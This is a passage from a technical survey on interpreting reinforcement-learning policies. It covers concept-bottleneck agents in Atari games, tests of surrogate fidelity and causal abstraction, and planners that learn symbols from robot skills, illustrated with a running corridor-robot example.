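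Like a successful probe, a feature may capture information that the policy doesn't use. Accurate reconstruction of a layer shows that the features preserve its information, and accurate prediction of actions shows that this information is related to behaviour, but neither shows that the policy's later layers use a particular feature. Testing that requires strengthening or removing the feature and seeing whether the agent acts differently, as Bush and colleagues did with their probe vectors.

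### Concept bottlenecks and a shortcut in Pong

A concept bottleneck avoids this uncertainty by making the policy decide through named concepts. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) builds such agents, called SCoBots, for Atari games. A SCoBot starts from a list of the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and colour. Fixed formulas then compute relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them. The part that chooses the action receives only these values. It is a small neural network during training, and VIPER then turns it into a decision tree.

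SCoBots scored at least as well as ordinary neural agents in all nine games and slightly better in five. However, people had removed concepts they considered irrelevant and added extra rewards in some games, and the object lists came from the games' memory rather than the screen. Delfosse and colleagues also simulated a less reliable detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the others by a few pixels. With this detector, agents that used neural networks in place of the trees still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo.

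In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree for this game mainly compared the height of the agent's paddle with the height of the opponent's and, surprisingly, made little use of the ball's position. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation of over 99%. The image of the ball also flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

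Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while letting it play as usual. The scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary neural agents fell to about the level of random play. Hiding the opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which alone could disrupt a network that works from images. A second modified game avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it after it returns the ball. Delfosse and colleagues cite the results from both games as evidence against importance maps, a common explanation method that highlights the parts of the image that seem to affect a decision. The maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to be playing for the right reasons.

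A probe could have been just as misleading. If a network tracked only the opponent's paddle, a probe for the ball's height would still score very well in normal games, because the two heights are almost the same. A bottleneck shows the difference by listing the ball and the opponent as separate inputs to the decision.

It also makes the problem easy to fix. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which played well whether or not the opponent was visible. In Kangaroo, agents had learned to collect points by punching monkeys on the bottom floor instead of climbing up to rescue a baby kangaroo. The researchers used the concepts to add a reward based on the distance to the baby, and SCoBots trained with it completed the level.

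As with logical rules, the vocabulary limits what such an agent can do. SCoBots describe the screen as a list of objects, which represents the maze in Ms. Pac-Man poorly. Delfosse and colleagues leave extending the method to mazes and platforms for future work.

### How information leaks past a bottleneck

Some designs deliberately let information bypass the named concepts. Delfosse and colleagues describe an earlier system with an optional "residual" layer, which sends unnamed information to the part that chooses the action. This can help when the vocabulary is incomplete, but the named concepts may no longer explain the decision. SCoBots leave this layer out.

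Information can also leak through the concepts themselves. Suppose the corridor robot's bottleneck has a single concept, "low battery", with a value between 0 and 1. If the network learns this concept together with the policy, it might output 0.91 when the robot is near the charger and 0.97 when it is far away. A person would read both as "the battery is low", but the rest of the policy could use the difference to work out the robot's position. The explanation would then leave out position, just as the observer's summary did.

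Rounding each concept to true or false closes this channel, but it also discards differences that the policy may legitimately need. Another remedy is to define or train the concepts separately from the policy, so that training for reward cannot change what they mean. SCoBots do this by computing relations with fixed formulas, whereas GRAIL adjusts its definitions to improve the score.

One can check for a leak by changing each concept's exact value to one that a person would read the same way, such as from 0.97 to 0.91. If the agent's action changes, the policy is using something that the concept's name does not describe. But this test would not have caught the Pong shortcut, because the number for the opponent's height was labeled correctly and the agent could also use it to locate the ball.

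## How can one test whether the symbols describe what the policy does?

A surrogate can resemble a policy in several ways. It may earn the same return, choose the same actions in the situations the agent usually meets, or still match the policy's actions when those situations change. It may also respond as the policy does when someone alters an input or a number inside the network. Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the next, and most of the methods described so far have evidence for only one or two.

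### Four tests

| Test | What to compare | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal return | The average return when each controls the agent | They may earn it through different actions |
| Equal actions | Their choices in the states the policy usually visits | They may differ in other states |
| Equal actions under changed conditions | Their choices after the task or surroundings change | They may make the same choices in different ways |
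| Equal response to interventions | Their choices after someone changes one input or internal value | The match may come from the way the researcher linked the symbols to the network |

The corridor robot turns back in cell x when its charge is below 0.1 + 0.05x, and each cell of travel costs 0.05 of a full charge. Suppose it works only in cells 3 to 5 and earns a reward for every safe return to the charger. The rule "return below 0.3" also gets it home every time, so the return gap is zero. But the two act differently. In cell 5 with a charge of 0.32, the policy turns back and the rule keeps working. (The pruned Atari machines, which kept their scores while ignoring the screen, were a real case of this.)

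Comparing actions only in cell 4, where the two thresholds are equal, will show perfect agreement, but that agreement ends once the robot works in other cells.

The full formula, 0.1 + 0.05x, holds in every cell, but it could still mislead. Suppose the robot can tell its position either by counting wheel turns or by measuring the strength of a radio signal from the charger. An engineer assumes the network uses the wheel count, but it uses the signal. As long as both methods work, the engineer's description predicts every action correctly, even in a longer corridor. The error shows only if someone weakens the signal without moving the robot, which then turns back too early.

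### The same rule, three scores

The corridor robot shows how much fidelity can depend on which states count. In cell x, the rule and the policy disagree when the charge is between 0.3 and 0.1 + 0.05x. If every cell and every charge is equally likely, the figures are:

| Where the robot is | Agreement of "return below 0.3" | Agreement of "never return" |
|---|---|---|
| All ten cells | 87.5% | 67.5% |
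| Cells 3 to 5 | 96.7% | 70% |
| Cells 7 to 9 | 80% | 50% |

The rule scores 80% in the outer cells, but following it there would strand the robot. A charge of 0.3 lasts for six cells, so a robot that turns back at that charge just gets home from cell 6 and fails to get home from cell 7 or beyond. A test could easily miss this failure. If the robot spends nine-tenths of its time in cells 3 to 5 and the rest in cells 7 to 9, the overall agreement is 95%.

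Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, writes the overall disagreement as a weighted average,

D = μ₁D₁ + μ₂D₂ + …,

where μₖ is the share of test cases in region k and Dₖ is the disagreement there. Burger fitted simple surrogates to a classifier, each meant to explain its behaviour near one of 50 chosen inputs. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the classifier's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the chosen input. The surrogates were therefore least accurate in the place they were supposed to explain.

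A bare percentage can also mislead because a rule that never sends the robot home still agrees with the policy in two-thirds of states, as the last column of the robot's table shows. Burger therefore compares a surrogate with a reference, using the score 1 − D(surrogate)/D(reference). The score is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate no better than the reference. With "never return" as the reference, the robot's surrogate scores 1 − 0.125/0.325, or about 0.62.

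*ReShap* reports an extreme case in which one network trained on Ms. Pac-Man took the same action in every recorded state. Every surrogate matched it perfectly, so the match can't be used to judge the surrogates.

A surrogate with higher fidelity can earn a lower return, as in the task that Bastani and colleagues constructed. In *ReShap*, a decision tree chose the same action as one lunar-landing network in 78% of states, and a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action, did so in 73%. The tree earned 46% of the network's return, and the regression earned 198%.

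### Changed conditions

Two policies can behave identically in one environment and differently in another. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks on the same expert's choices and used a model checker to find networks that take the same action in every state they can reach. These networks still differed in which inputs most affected their outputs. When the environment was changed, a combination of the networks could be more reliable than a single one, which would be impossible if they all still acted alike. A tree that perfectly copies one of these networks in the original environment therefore copies them all there, but it cannot match them all in the new one.

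An older example of falling fidelity is less clear. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) summarised a simulated agent's policy as a graph whose nodes are groups of similar states. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The graphs predicted 63.4% of its actions in normal runs but only 42.8% when an adversary forced it to take harmful actions in risky states. But Shefin and colleagues made new graphs for the runs under attack, so the fall does not show that one fixed description stopped working. The new graphs may have fitted badly because some of the actions were the adversary's. Applying the original graphs to the runs under attack would have been a more direct test.

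Supervised learning offers indirect evidence, since its models predict a number or label once and don't have to live with the consequences. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained networks to predict a number and then fitted linear formulas to the networks' outputs. The measure was R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula no better than always guessing the average. On medical insurance costs, the results were:

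| Comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Linear copy against the network's predictions | 0.92 |
| Network against the true costs | 0.87 |
| Linear formula trained on the true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear copy against the true costs | 0.67 |

The copy reproduced most of the network's behavior but lost what made the network useful. It predicted costs less accurately than an equally simple formula developed without using the network.

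In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices using only the middle 80% of incomes. The copy's fit to the network was about 0.65 in that range but fell to 0.29 for the lowest incomes. For the highest incomes, the fit stayed at about 0.65, but the copy predicted prices better than the network did. The fidelity score can therefore stay steady even when the copy becomes more accurate than the network.

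Testers also have to choose changes that could happen. Explanation methods often create new test cases by adding random noise to real ones. When Burger did this with census records, about 73% of the new records broke a physical constraint, for example by having negative capital gains. A surrogate's mistakes on such records matter little because the records could not occur, just as the corridor robot could not have a charge of −0.2.

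### Criteria that disagree

Even with fixed inputs, two reasonable criteria can disagree about which explanation is more faithful. Suppose the corridor robot has two battery gauges. Its network sets the probability of turning back to 0.7 if at least one gauge reads low, and adds 0.3 if the robot is far from the charger. Both gauges now read low and the robot is far away, so it is certain to turn back. One explanation is that gauge A reads low, and another is that the robot is far from the charger.

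| Explanation | Probability of turning back if only this input is kept | Probability if only this input is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge A reads low | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| The robot is far away | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Sufficiency keeps only the inputs that an explanation names and favours the explanation that best preserves the decision. Here, that is the explanation that names gauge A. Comprehensiveness removes the named inputs and favours the explanation whose removal changes the decision most. It favours the explanation that names the distance, because the policy can use gauge B when gauge A is removed.

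Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of three common criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They then write eight criteria in a common form that separates the comparisons each one makes, what it counts as a good result and how it combines the results. They argue that the criteria usually measure different things. For example, "because gauge A reads low" could mean that the low reading was enough to send the robot back, or that the robot would have carried on without it.

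Their analysis covers explanations of single predictions, not whole policies, but the argument also applies to the four tests. Equal return may be enough if the symbolic policy is only meant to replace the network. But "the robot turns back because it has worked out how much charge it needs to get home" is a claim about the network's internal steps, and only an intervention can test that.

### Swapping values between two runs

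Causal abstraction extends the kind of intervention used on the Sokoban agent to a whole symbolic model, including its intermediate steps. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied it to neural networks, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss what it can establish. The test works as follows:

1. Write the description as a small program with at least one intermediate variable.
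2. Choose a map that links this variable to some of the network's internal values.
3. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source.
4. Run the base input again, but replace the linked values with those from the source run. Let the rest of the network continue as usual.
5. Make the same swap in the program and see whether it gives the same output as the network.
6. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs.

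Interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the share of pairs on which the outputs match. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to measure how closely a program approximates a network.

For the corridor robot, the program might compute the charge needed to get home from cell x, N = 0.05x, and turn back if the robot's charge b is below N + 0.1. Suppose the robot is at cell 8 with a charge of 0.42 in the base run, and at cell 2 with a charge of 0.15 in the source run. It turns back in both. If the source's N of 0.10 is put into the base run, the program compares 0.42 with 0.20 and keeps working. If the network also keeps working when its linked values are swapped in the same way, this is good evidence that those values play the role of N in the decision, because the robot turned back in both original runs.

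Geiger and colleagues state the general requirement as an equation:

τ(Run(L after change i)) = Run(H after change ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the program, τ translates the network's values into the program's variables, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the program. Changing the network and then translating its values must give the same result as making the matching change in the program.

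Their main example is a task used to test abstract thinking in children and chimpanzees. The player sees two pairs of objects and must say whether both pairs have the same relation. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both are mismatched, and "no" if only one pair matches. A natural program for this task has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second does, and a final step that compares the two variables.

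In a small network that Geiger and colleagues wrote by hand, the numbers x₁ and x₂ stand for the objects in the first pair. One unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). The two units are equal only if the objects match, so together they represent the program's first variable. Suppose the first pair in the base matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". Replacing the two units' values with those from a run in which the first pair was mismatched should change the answer to "yes".

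Trained networks are rarely so tidy. In a network that had learned this task, Geiger and colleagues report, no separate groups of units corresponded to the program's variables. The variables appeared only after a rotation, which describes a layer's values along new axes, each a weighted sum of the original units. Distributed alignment search, the method introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds such a rotation by training it to make the swaps come out as the program predicts. (One can also train the network instead of the map. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses swaps during training to give a network the structure of a chosen program.)

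### When the map does the work

A map trained to pass the swap test may pass it even if the symbols don't describe what the policy does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, it can perfectly match a network that solves a task to any program that solves the same task. The proof's other main assumptions are that the network is large enough for the program's variables, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer can still lead to every output.

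The reason is that such a map can do the computing itself. If a layer preserves everything about the input, the map can recover the input, compute what the program would output after a swap, and put the network into a state that produces that output. The result then shows what the map can do rather than how the network works. Geiger and colleagues compare this with an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation.

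Sutter and colleagues found that this problem also arises in practice. They tested language models of several sizes on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to name Juana as the recipient. The program they compared with the models has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, swap accuracy reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights. In the largest model, the flexible map worked almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

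As with probes, a useful check is to run the same search on an untrained network. If the search succeeds there too, its success probably comes from the map rather than from anything the trained network learned.

Although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, researchers may not be able to find it in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues also tried a program that copies the first object and computes everything else in one final step. Its swap accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because even their most flexible maps were too small.

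The usual reply is to restrict the maps, for example to rotations. A rotation can pick out information the network already stores in a simple form, but it cannot carry out a long calculation. The restriction is hard to justify, because some networks seem to store information in more complicated ways. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to think the relevant information is stored linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

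Geiger and colleagues accept that even an unrestricted match counts as implementing a program in a minimal sense, because it lets someone control the network through the program's variables. But they deny that every such match is an explanation. A good explanation should predict what happens with new kinds of input. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing relations should also solve it with arrows, as long as they can tell up from down.

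The flexible maps do badly by this standard. They worked on new sentences with familiar names, but swap accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. So it is not enough to test a map on held-out examples of the same kind.

Even a linear map can make a false description appear correct. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to confirm the absurd description that a language model uses a singular verb after "the man" and a plural verb after "the woman", which no competent model does. But a model's internal values contain one direction that separates men from women and another that shifts the verb from singular to plural. A map can combine the two into one slanted direction. Swapping values along that direction then turns a difference in gender into a change of verb, although the model itself never connects the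 two. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation was enough to produce this result.

The same thing can happen with a sensible description. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. If a language model did this too, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a map that produced such changes in a model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. They then deleted the two dimensions the map had found, and the accuracy fell only to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model therefore hardly seems to need these dimensions for addition, even though changing them can alter its answers. (Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence but not proof.)

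A deletion should therefore follow a successful swap. If the corridor robot's network uses the values linked to N, deleting them should make the robot worse at deciding when to turn back. None of the swap experiments above involved an agent acting over many steps, where a change at one step can also affect everything the agent sees afterwards.

### When several descriptions fit

A description can pass every available test without being the only correct one. The corridor robot could compute the charge needed to get home and check whether it has that much plus 0.1. Or it could compute the charge it would have left on arrival, R = b − 0.05x, and check whether that is below 0.1. The two programs choose the same action in every state, so comparing actions can't show which one the robot uses.

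Swaps can separate the two programs in some networks. If a layer stores only R, nothing in it corresponds to N, and only the second program passes at that layer. But if the layer stores b and N as two separate numbers, both programs pass. With the same base and source as before, swapping N alone makes the robot keep working, as the first program predicts. Changing both numbers so that their difference equals the source's R, 0.05, makes the robot turn back, as the second predicts. Both programs accurately describe this layer, and there may be no answer to which one the robot "really" uses.

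Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that a single network often has several valid explanations. They studied networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for every candidate explanation to be checked. Several parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and one part could have several interpretations. Several programs could pass the swap test on the same network, and a single program could pass when matched to different parts of it. Larger networks have more parts that a program could match, so there is little reason to expect them to have unique descriptions.

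Greater accuracy would not settle the question, because the most accurate description of a network is the network itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that under its formal definition of an interpretation, every circuit (a part of a network that does a particular job) is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one.

Different models trained on the same data can perform about equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes a group of such models as a Rashomon set. An explanation of one member may be wrong about another. Gross and colleagues mention earlier work on driving in which models with similar accuracy gave very different explanations of the same predictions. An engineer who retrains a policy should therefore test the old description against the new policy, even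 if both policies behave the same way.

The best way to test competing descriptions is to find a case where their predictions differ. In the ten-cell corridor, a decision tree with a separate threshold for each cell matches the formula exactly. In a longer corridor, a tree that treats every cell beyond the ninth like the ninth would turn back at a charge of 0.55 in cell 15, while the formula gives 0.85. Putting the robot in cell 15 with a charge of 0.7 would show which is right, or that neither is. If no such case exists, people can choose whichever description is shorter or easier to use, but they should not claim that the network works only that way. A claim that all the surviving descriptions share, such as "the decision depends on position as well as charge", is safer than the details of any one of them.

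Sometimes one must choose between a simple description with a few errors and a complicated one with none. Suppose the network follows the formula everywhere except in cell 6, where it turns back at 0.36 instead of 0.40. Adding an exception for cell 6 makes the description exact. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler version may still explain more, because it lets one describe the behavior in cell 6 as a mistake, which further training might correct. But an engineer who has to predict whether the robot will get home from cell 6 needs the exception.

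## How can an agent plan with symbols learned from its own skills?

To plan a trip for the corridor robot, a program needs to know which skills the robot can run in sequence and where they will leave it, but not how the robot turns its wheels. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) proved in *From Skills to Symbols* that this requirement determines which symbols the agent needs. The vocabulary therefore follows from the skills, whereas people chose the predicates for most of the logical rules described earlier.

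### Preconditions and images

A skill's precondition set, Pre(o), contains every state in which the agent can start skill o. The skill's image from a set of states X, Im(X, o), contains every state the agent might end up in after running o from a state in X.

Suppose a plan consists of skill o₁ followed by skill o₂, and the agent starts somewhere in a set Z. It is certain to be able to carry out the plan if, and only if,

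Z ⊆ Pre(o₁) and Im(Z, o₁) ⊆ Pre(o₂).

In words, the agent must be able to start the first skill from anywhere in Z, and the second from anywhere the first might end. Each further step adds a condition of the same kind. Konidaris and colleagues treat the goal as a final skill that does nothing and can start only in goal states, so the same test also checks whether the plan reaches the goal.

Symbols for the preconditions and images are sufficient for planning because this test uses nothing else. They are also necessary if the agent must judge every possible plan correctly. A one-step plan from state s works exactly when s is in the skill's precondition set, so anything that gives the right answer for all one-step plans determines that set. Similarly, the right answers for two-step plans determine whether each image fits inside the next skill's precondition set.

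The planner can approximate a skill's image, the set of states the skill may end in, as long as this doesn't change its conclusions about which skills can run next. A robot hand that moves to a button may stop slightly to the left or right of it, depending on where it started. If the hand can press the button from either position, the planner can ignore the difference.

Some skills have no useful symbols because they send each starting state to a different end state without any pattern. But many skills bring the agent to much the same place wherever it starts. For these, a single set of every state in which the skill can end, called its effect set, can replace the separate images. The planner can then draw an arrow from o₁ to o₂ whenever the effect set of o₁ lies inside Pre(o₂), and search for a path along these arrows. Other skills change only part of the state. Opening a door doesn't move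 a cup on the table, so the planner updates its information about the door and keeps what it had about the cup.

### Splitting a symbol

Suppose the corridor has a door with a lever at cell 2 and a door with a round knob at cell 7, and the robot's gripper can turn only the lever. The robot has two skills, "go to the nearest door" and "open the door". The first can start anywhere and ends at cell 2 or cell 7. The second can start only at cell 2.

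If the planner has one symbol, "at a door", for the result of the first skill, it has to reject the plan of going to the nearest door and opening it, because the effect set {2, 7} is not inside the precondition set {2}. But the plan would work for a robot that starts in cell 1.

The solution is to divide the first skill according to where it starts:

| Skill | Starts in | Ends in | Can the robot then open the door? |
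|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the nearest door | Cells 0–9 | Cell 2 or 7 | Not always |
| The same, from the left half | Cells 0–4 | Cell 2 | Yes |
| The same, from the right half | Cells 5–9 | Cell 7 | No |

The symbol "at a door" has become two symbols, "at the lever door" and "at the knob door". The planner now accepts the plan from the left half of the corridor and rejects it from the right half, although the policy that drives the robot has not changed.

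### Uncertain outcomes

A yes-or-no test is fragile when the agent has to learn the sets from experience. Konidaris and colleagues found this in a simulated playroom, where an agent must operate a light, music, a ball and a bell in the right order to make a monkey cry out. They first wrote the sets by hand, and their method reduced the 33 continuous numbers describing the room to 20 symbols. Using these symbols, a standard planning program found a 13-step solution in about 3 milliseconds, while a simpler planner that worked with the sets directly took about 3 seconds.

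Learning the precondition and effect sets from examples introduced small errors that made them unsuitable for planning. The agent's hand stops within 0.05 units of an object, and the agent can use the object from anywhere within that distance. If the learned effect set is even slightly too wide to fit inside the learned precondition set, the planner rejects a plan that works.

The probabilistic version of the theory avoids this. The precondition becomes the probability that the skill can start in each state, and the image becomes a probability distribution over end states. The chance that the agent can carry out a whole plan is the product, over its steps j, of

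∫ Preⱼ(s) Zⱼ₋₁(s) ds,

where Zⱼ₋₁ is the distribution of states after the earlier steps. Konidaris and colleagues proved that these two ingredients are enough to calculate this chance for any plan. An estimate of each skill's reward then gives the plan's expected reward.

Splitting still matters. If the corridor robot is equally likely to start in any cell, the plan's estimated chance of success using the symbol "at a door" is 50%, but the true chance is 100% from the left half and 0% from the right. Small chances of failure also add up over a long plan, as a copied policy's errors do over a long episode.

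### A treasure hunt and a bottle

In the Treasure Game, a computer game with ladders, doors, handles and a key, an agent ran its nine ready-made skills, such as climbing a ladder and jumping left, at random 4,000 times. It then split the skills into 39 variants and formed 30 symbols. A standard planner used these symbols to solve the game in under a fifth of a second, although the shortest solution has 42 steps and takes about 3,800 low-level actions. The agent also learned that one jump reaches a ledge only about half the time. Many of its 345 rules were useless because they described positions inside solid blocks.

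Konidaris and colleagues also tested the method on a two-armed robot that had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. The robot learned its symbols from depth images, its position on a map and its joint angles, using 167 skill executions that the researchers chose by hand. It then found each plan in about 5 milliseconds.

To take the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, the robot opened the cooler but left the bottle inside. It went to the cupboard, switched off the light, opened the door and then returned for the bottle. It had to work in this order because it needed both hands free to open the cupboard, the open door blocked the light switch, and the light was too bright for it to find anything inside the cupboard.

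The learned rules contained some errors. For example, one rule included a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard would flip the light switch, because of a flaw in a single compressed image.

### SkillWrapper

The bottle robot's symbols had names like "symbol3", and people had to study averaged images to work out what they meant. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) can instead generate predicates in words and label them true or false from a picture. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) combines this ability with the older theory.

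Their robot treats its skills as black boxes. It can run a skill and see whether it succeeds, but it doesn't know in advance where the skill works or what it changes. The aim is a symbolic model that is sound and complete. In a sound model, every plan leads where the model predicts. In a complete model, there is a plan for every task that the skills can solve. Yang and colleagues prove that a model learned by their method has both properties if, for every skill, it identifies exactly the states in which the skill succeeds and exactly the states that count as success. (The proof of soundness leaves out cases where two rules for one skill apply at once and predict different effects.)

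SkillWrapper starts with no predicates and repeats these steps:

1. GPT-5 suggests sequences of skills to try. The program prefers sequences that combine skills in new ways and that should include both successes and failures.
2. The robot runs a sequence, taking a picture before and after each skill and recording whether it succeeded.
3. The program looks for a success and a failure of the same skill that its model cannot tell apart. Either the model predicted that both would succeed, so a precondition is missing, or both changed the known predicates in the same way, so an effect is missing.
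4. GPT-5 compares the two cases and proposes a predicate that distinguishes them.
5. The program relearns its rules with the new predicate and checks them against all the recorded executions. It keeps the predicate if the rules get enough of them right.
6. To write the final rules, the program groups the successful runs of each skill by what they changed. A rule's preconditions are the relevant facts that were true at the start of every run in its group.

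Suppose a robot picks up a lettuce once but fails the second time because a bun is on top of it. If the model's only predicate is "the hand is empty", it predicts success both times. GPT-5 might then propose "nothing is resting on this object", which is close to a predicate that SkillWrapper invented in a simulated kitchen.

Once the program has resolved every such pair, its model agrees with every recorded execution. Yang and colleagues also prove that errors on new executions shrink towards zero as the robot collects more data, if GPT-5 judges every predicate correctly and the number of possible models is finite.

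The experiments met these conditions only loosely. The program kept a predicate only if its rules reached a minimum accuracy on the recorded executions, just over 60% in simulation and just over 50% on real robots. A model can therefore include a new predicate and still be wrong about many of those executions.

### How well SkillWrapper plans

The simulated kitchen had six objects and five skills. Yang and colleagues set 20 easy problems, 20 hard ones that took up to 15 steps, and 10 impossible ones, for which the right response was to return no plan.

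| Method | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates and rules written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper without its preferences among sequences | 76% | 24% | 80% |
| The simulator's built-in predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| Vision-language model choosing each action | 46% | 14% | 20% |
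| Predicates invented in batches from all the images | 23% | 2% | 63% |
| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4% | 0% | 100% |

The built-in predicates did badly on hard and impossible problems because none of them recorded whether an object had something on top of it, so the planner kept trying to pull objects out from the bottom of a stack. The last row shows why recognising impossible problems is weak evidence by itself. After random exploration, the robot had learned so little that it could hardly plan anything, so it usually found no solution even when one existed.

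If the model is sound and the agent reads the scene accurately, the first plan should always work. SkillWrapper tried an average of 6.3 plans on each hard problem. Planning with the expert's rules still took 4.2, so some of the failures probably came from misreading the images.

Misread images were also the main problem on a real one-armed robot. GPT-5's judgements were 87% accurate overall, but only 60% accurate for "the gripper is empty" and "the gripper is holding this object". A single wrong truth value can ruin a plan, and these two predicates caused all the planning failures, apparently because a sponge was hard to see against the background. SkillWrapper still solved about three-quarters of the problems in the kinds of scene it had trained on, compared with two-thirds for the expert's rules. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may be better at applying predicates that it worded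 itself.

A two-armed robot that spreads peanut butter can make permanent mistakes, since it can't pick up a dropped knife or clean the bread. SkillWrapper still overtook all the alternatives on this robot within five rounds of learning.

### Learning predicates from their effects

*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, December 2025) relies less on a language model to interpret images. Its system, UniPred, uses a language model to propose how each skill affects a predicate. For "the hand is empty", a good proposal is that picking up an object makes it false, putting one down makes it true and pushing a box leaves it unchanged.

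UniPred then trains a small neural classifier on demonstrations, without needing anyone to label the images, so that its output changes in this way. If the classifier can't fit the guess, UniPred returns the error score to the language model, which generates a new guess. In four simulated tasks, UniPred solved 94% of new problems with this loop and 25% with only the language model's first guess.

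UniPred also handles conditions that no single skill reliably brings about. For example, a robot should wipe a table only when there are no toys on it, but picking up a toy makes "no toys on the table" true only if that toy was the last one. UniPred tracks each toy separately and works out whether the table is clear after every step.

UniPred learned from 20 demonstrations of each of two real tasks, clearing a table and retrieving objects from clutter. It then produced workable plans from photographs in 92% and 98% of trials, though these covered only five new arrangements per task. Pix2Pred, which uses a vision-language model to judge predicates, succeeded in 33% and 18% of trials, even when given the right predicates. When a real robot carried out UniPred's plans, it scored 0.78 and 0.87 out of 1, not far below the 0.87 and 0.95 achieved when a person chose each skill.

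SkillWrapper needs less help at the start than UniPred, which relies on demonstrations and needs people to supply the predicates that define the goal and those whose values never change, such as an object's colour.

UniPred's predicates can also be harder to interpret, because the training determines when a classifier's output changes but not what it responds to. If a robot always folds its arms after putting something down, a classifier for "the hand is empty" could be detecting folded arms instead. Konidaris and colleagues read the bottle robot's "symbol3" as "not carrying an object", for example, but it described the pose in which the robot stowed its arms.

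### Predicting actions and predicates together

*Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (Quartey, Castro and colleagues, 2026) trains each skill's network to produce the symbols itself, whereas SkillWrapper and UniPred add symbols to skills from the outside. Given the current observation, the network generates a short sequence of movements and, for each step, its confidence that each predicate will be true. It starts with random numbers for both and refines them together over many rounds, so the predicted results should match the final movements.

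A planner chooses the next skill, and the robot runs it until the network's predictions indicate that the skill has achieved its effects. The planner then replans from the predicted state. In one simple simulated test task, the robot has to press a button to open a barrier before it can push two blocks through. Quartey and colleagues report that generating actions and predicates together usually matched or improved on learning them separately, and that the robot could carry out skill sequences it had never seen in training.

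In this method, people choose all the predicates, write the planner's rules and label the demonstrations. With a labelling tool, though, they only have to mark the moments when something changes.

### Why a sound plan doesn't explain the policy

These symbols all describe what a skill accomplishes, not how the policy chooses its movements. The test for a plan uses only each skill's possible start and end states. Two networks that open the same doors from the same positions therefore get the same symbols, even if one finds the handle by its shape and the other by its colour.

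The bottle robot is a useful check because its skills were ordinary programs, so the researchers knew how they worked. The robot found handles and other objects by looking for printed markers that the researchers had stuck next to them. None of the learned symbols represents these markers. Under the rules, the robot can open the cooler if it is in front of the closed cooler and its arms are free. If someone peeled off the marker, those conditions could still be met, but the skill could not start.

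Similarly, the symbols correctly record that the robot can take the bottle from the cupboard only when the light is off, but they leave out the reason, which is that the glare hides the markers.

A plan that works is no evidence that the symbols describe the policy faithfully, even if the model is provably sound. SkillWrapper's success on real robots is not evidence about neural policies either, because the skills there used motion planning and replayed movements. Some of UniPred's skills, such as pushing a box, were neural networks, but its symbols don't describe what in the camera image guides the arm.

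Quartey and colleagues use one network to produce both the movements and the predicates, but the predicates still may not explain the movements. The network could correctly predict that a door will be open without using that prediction to choose its movements. One could test this with an intervention of the kind described in the last section, by fixing the predicates at different values while the network refines its movements and seeing whether the movements change to match.

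### New skills and new tasks

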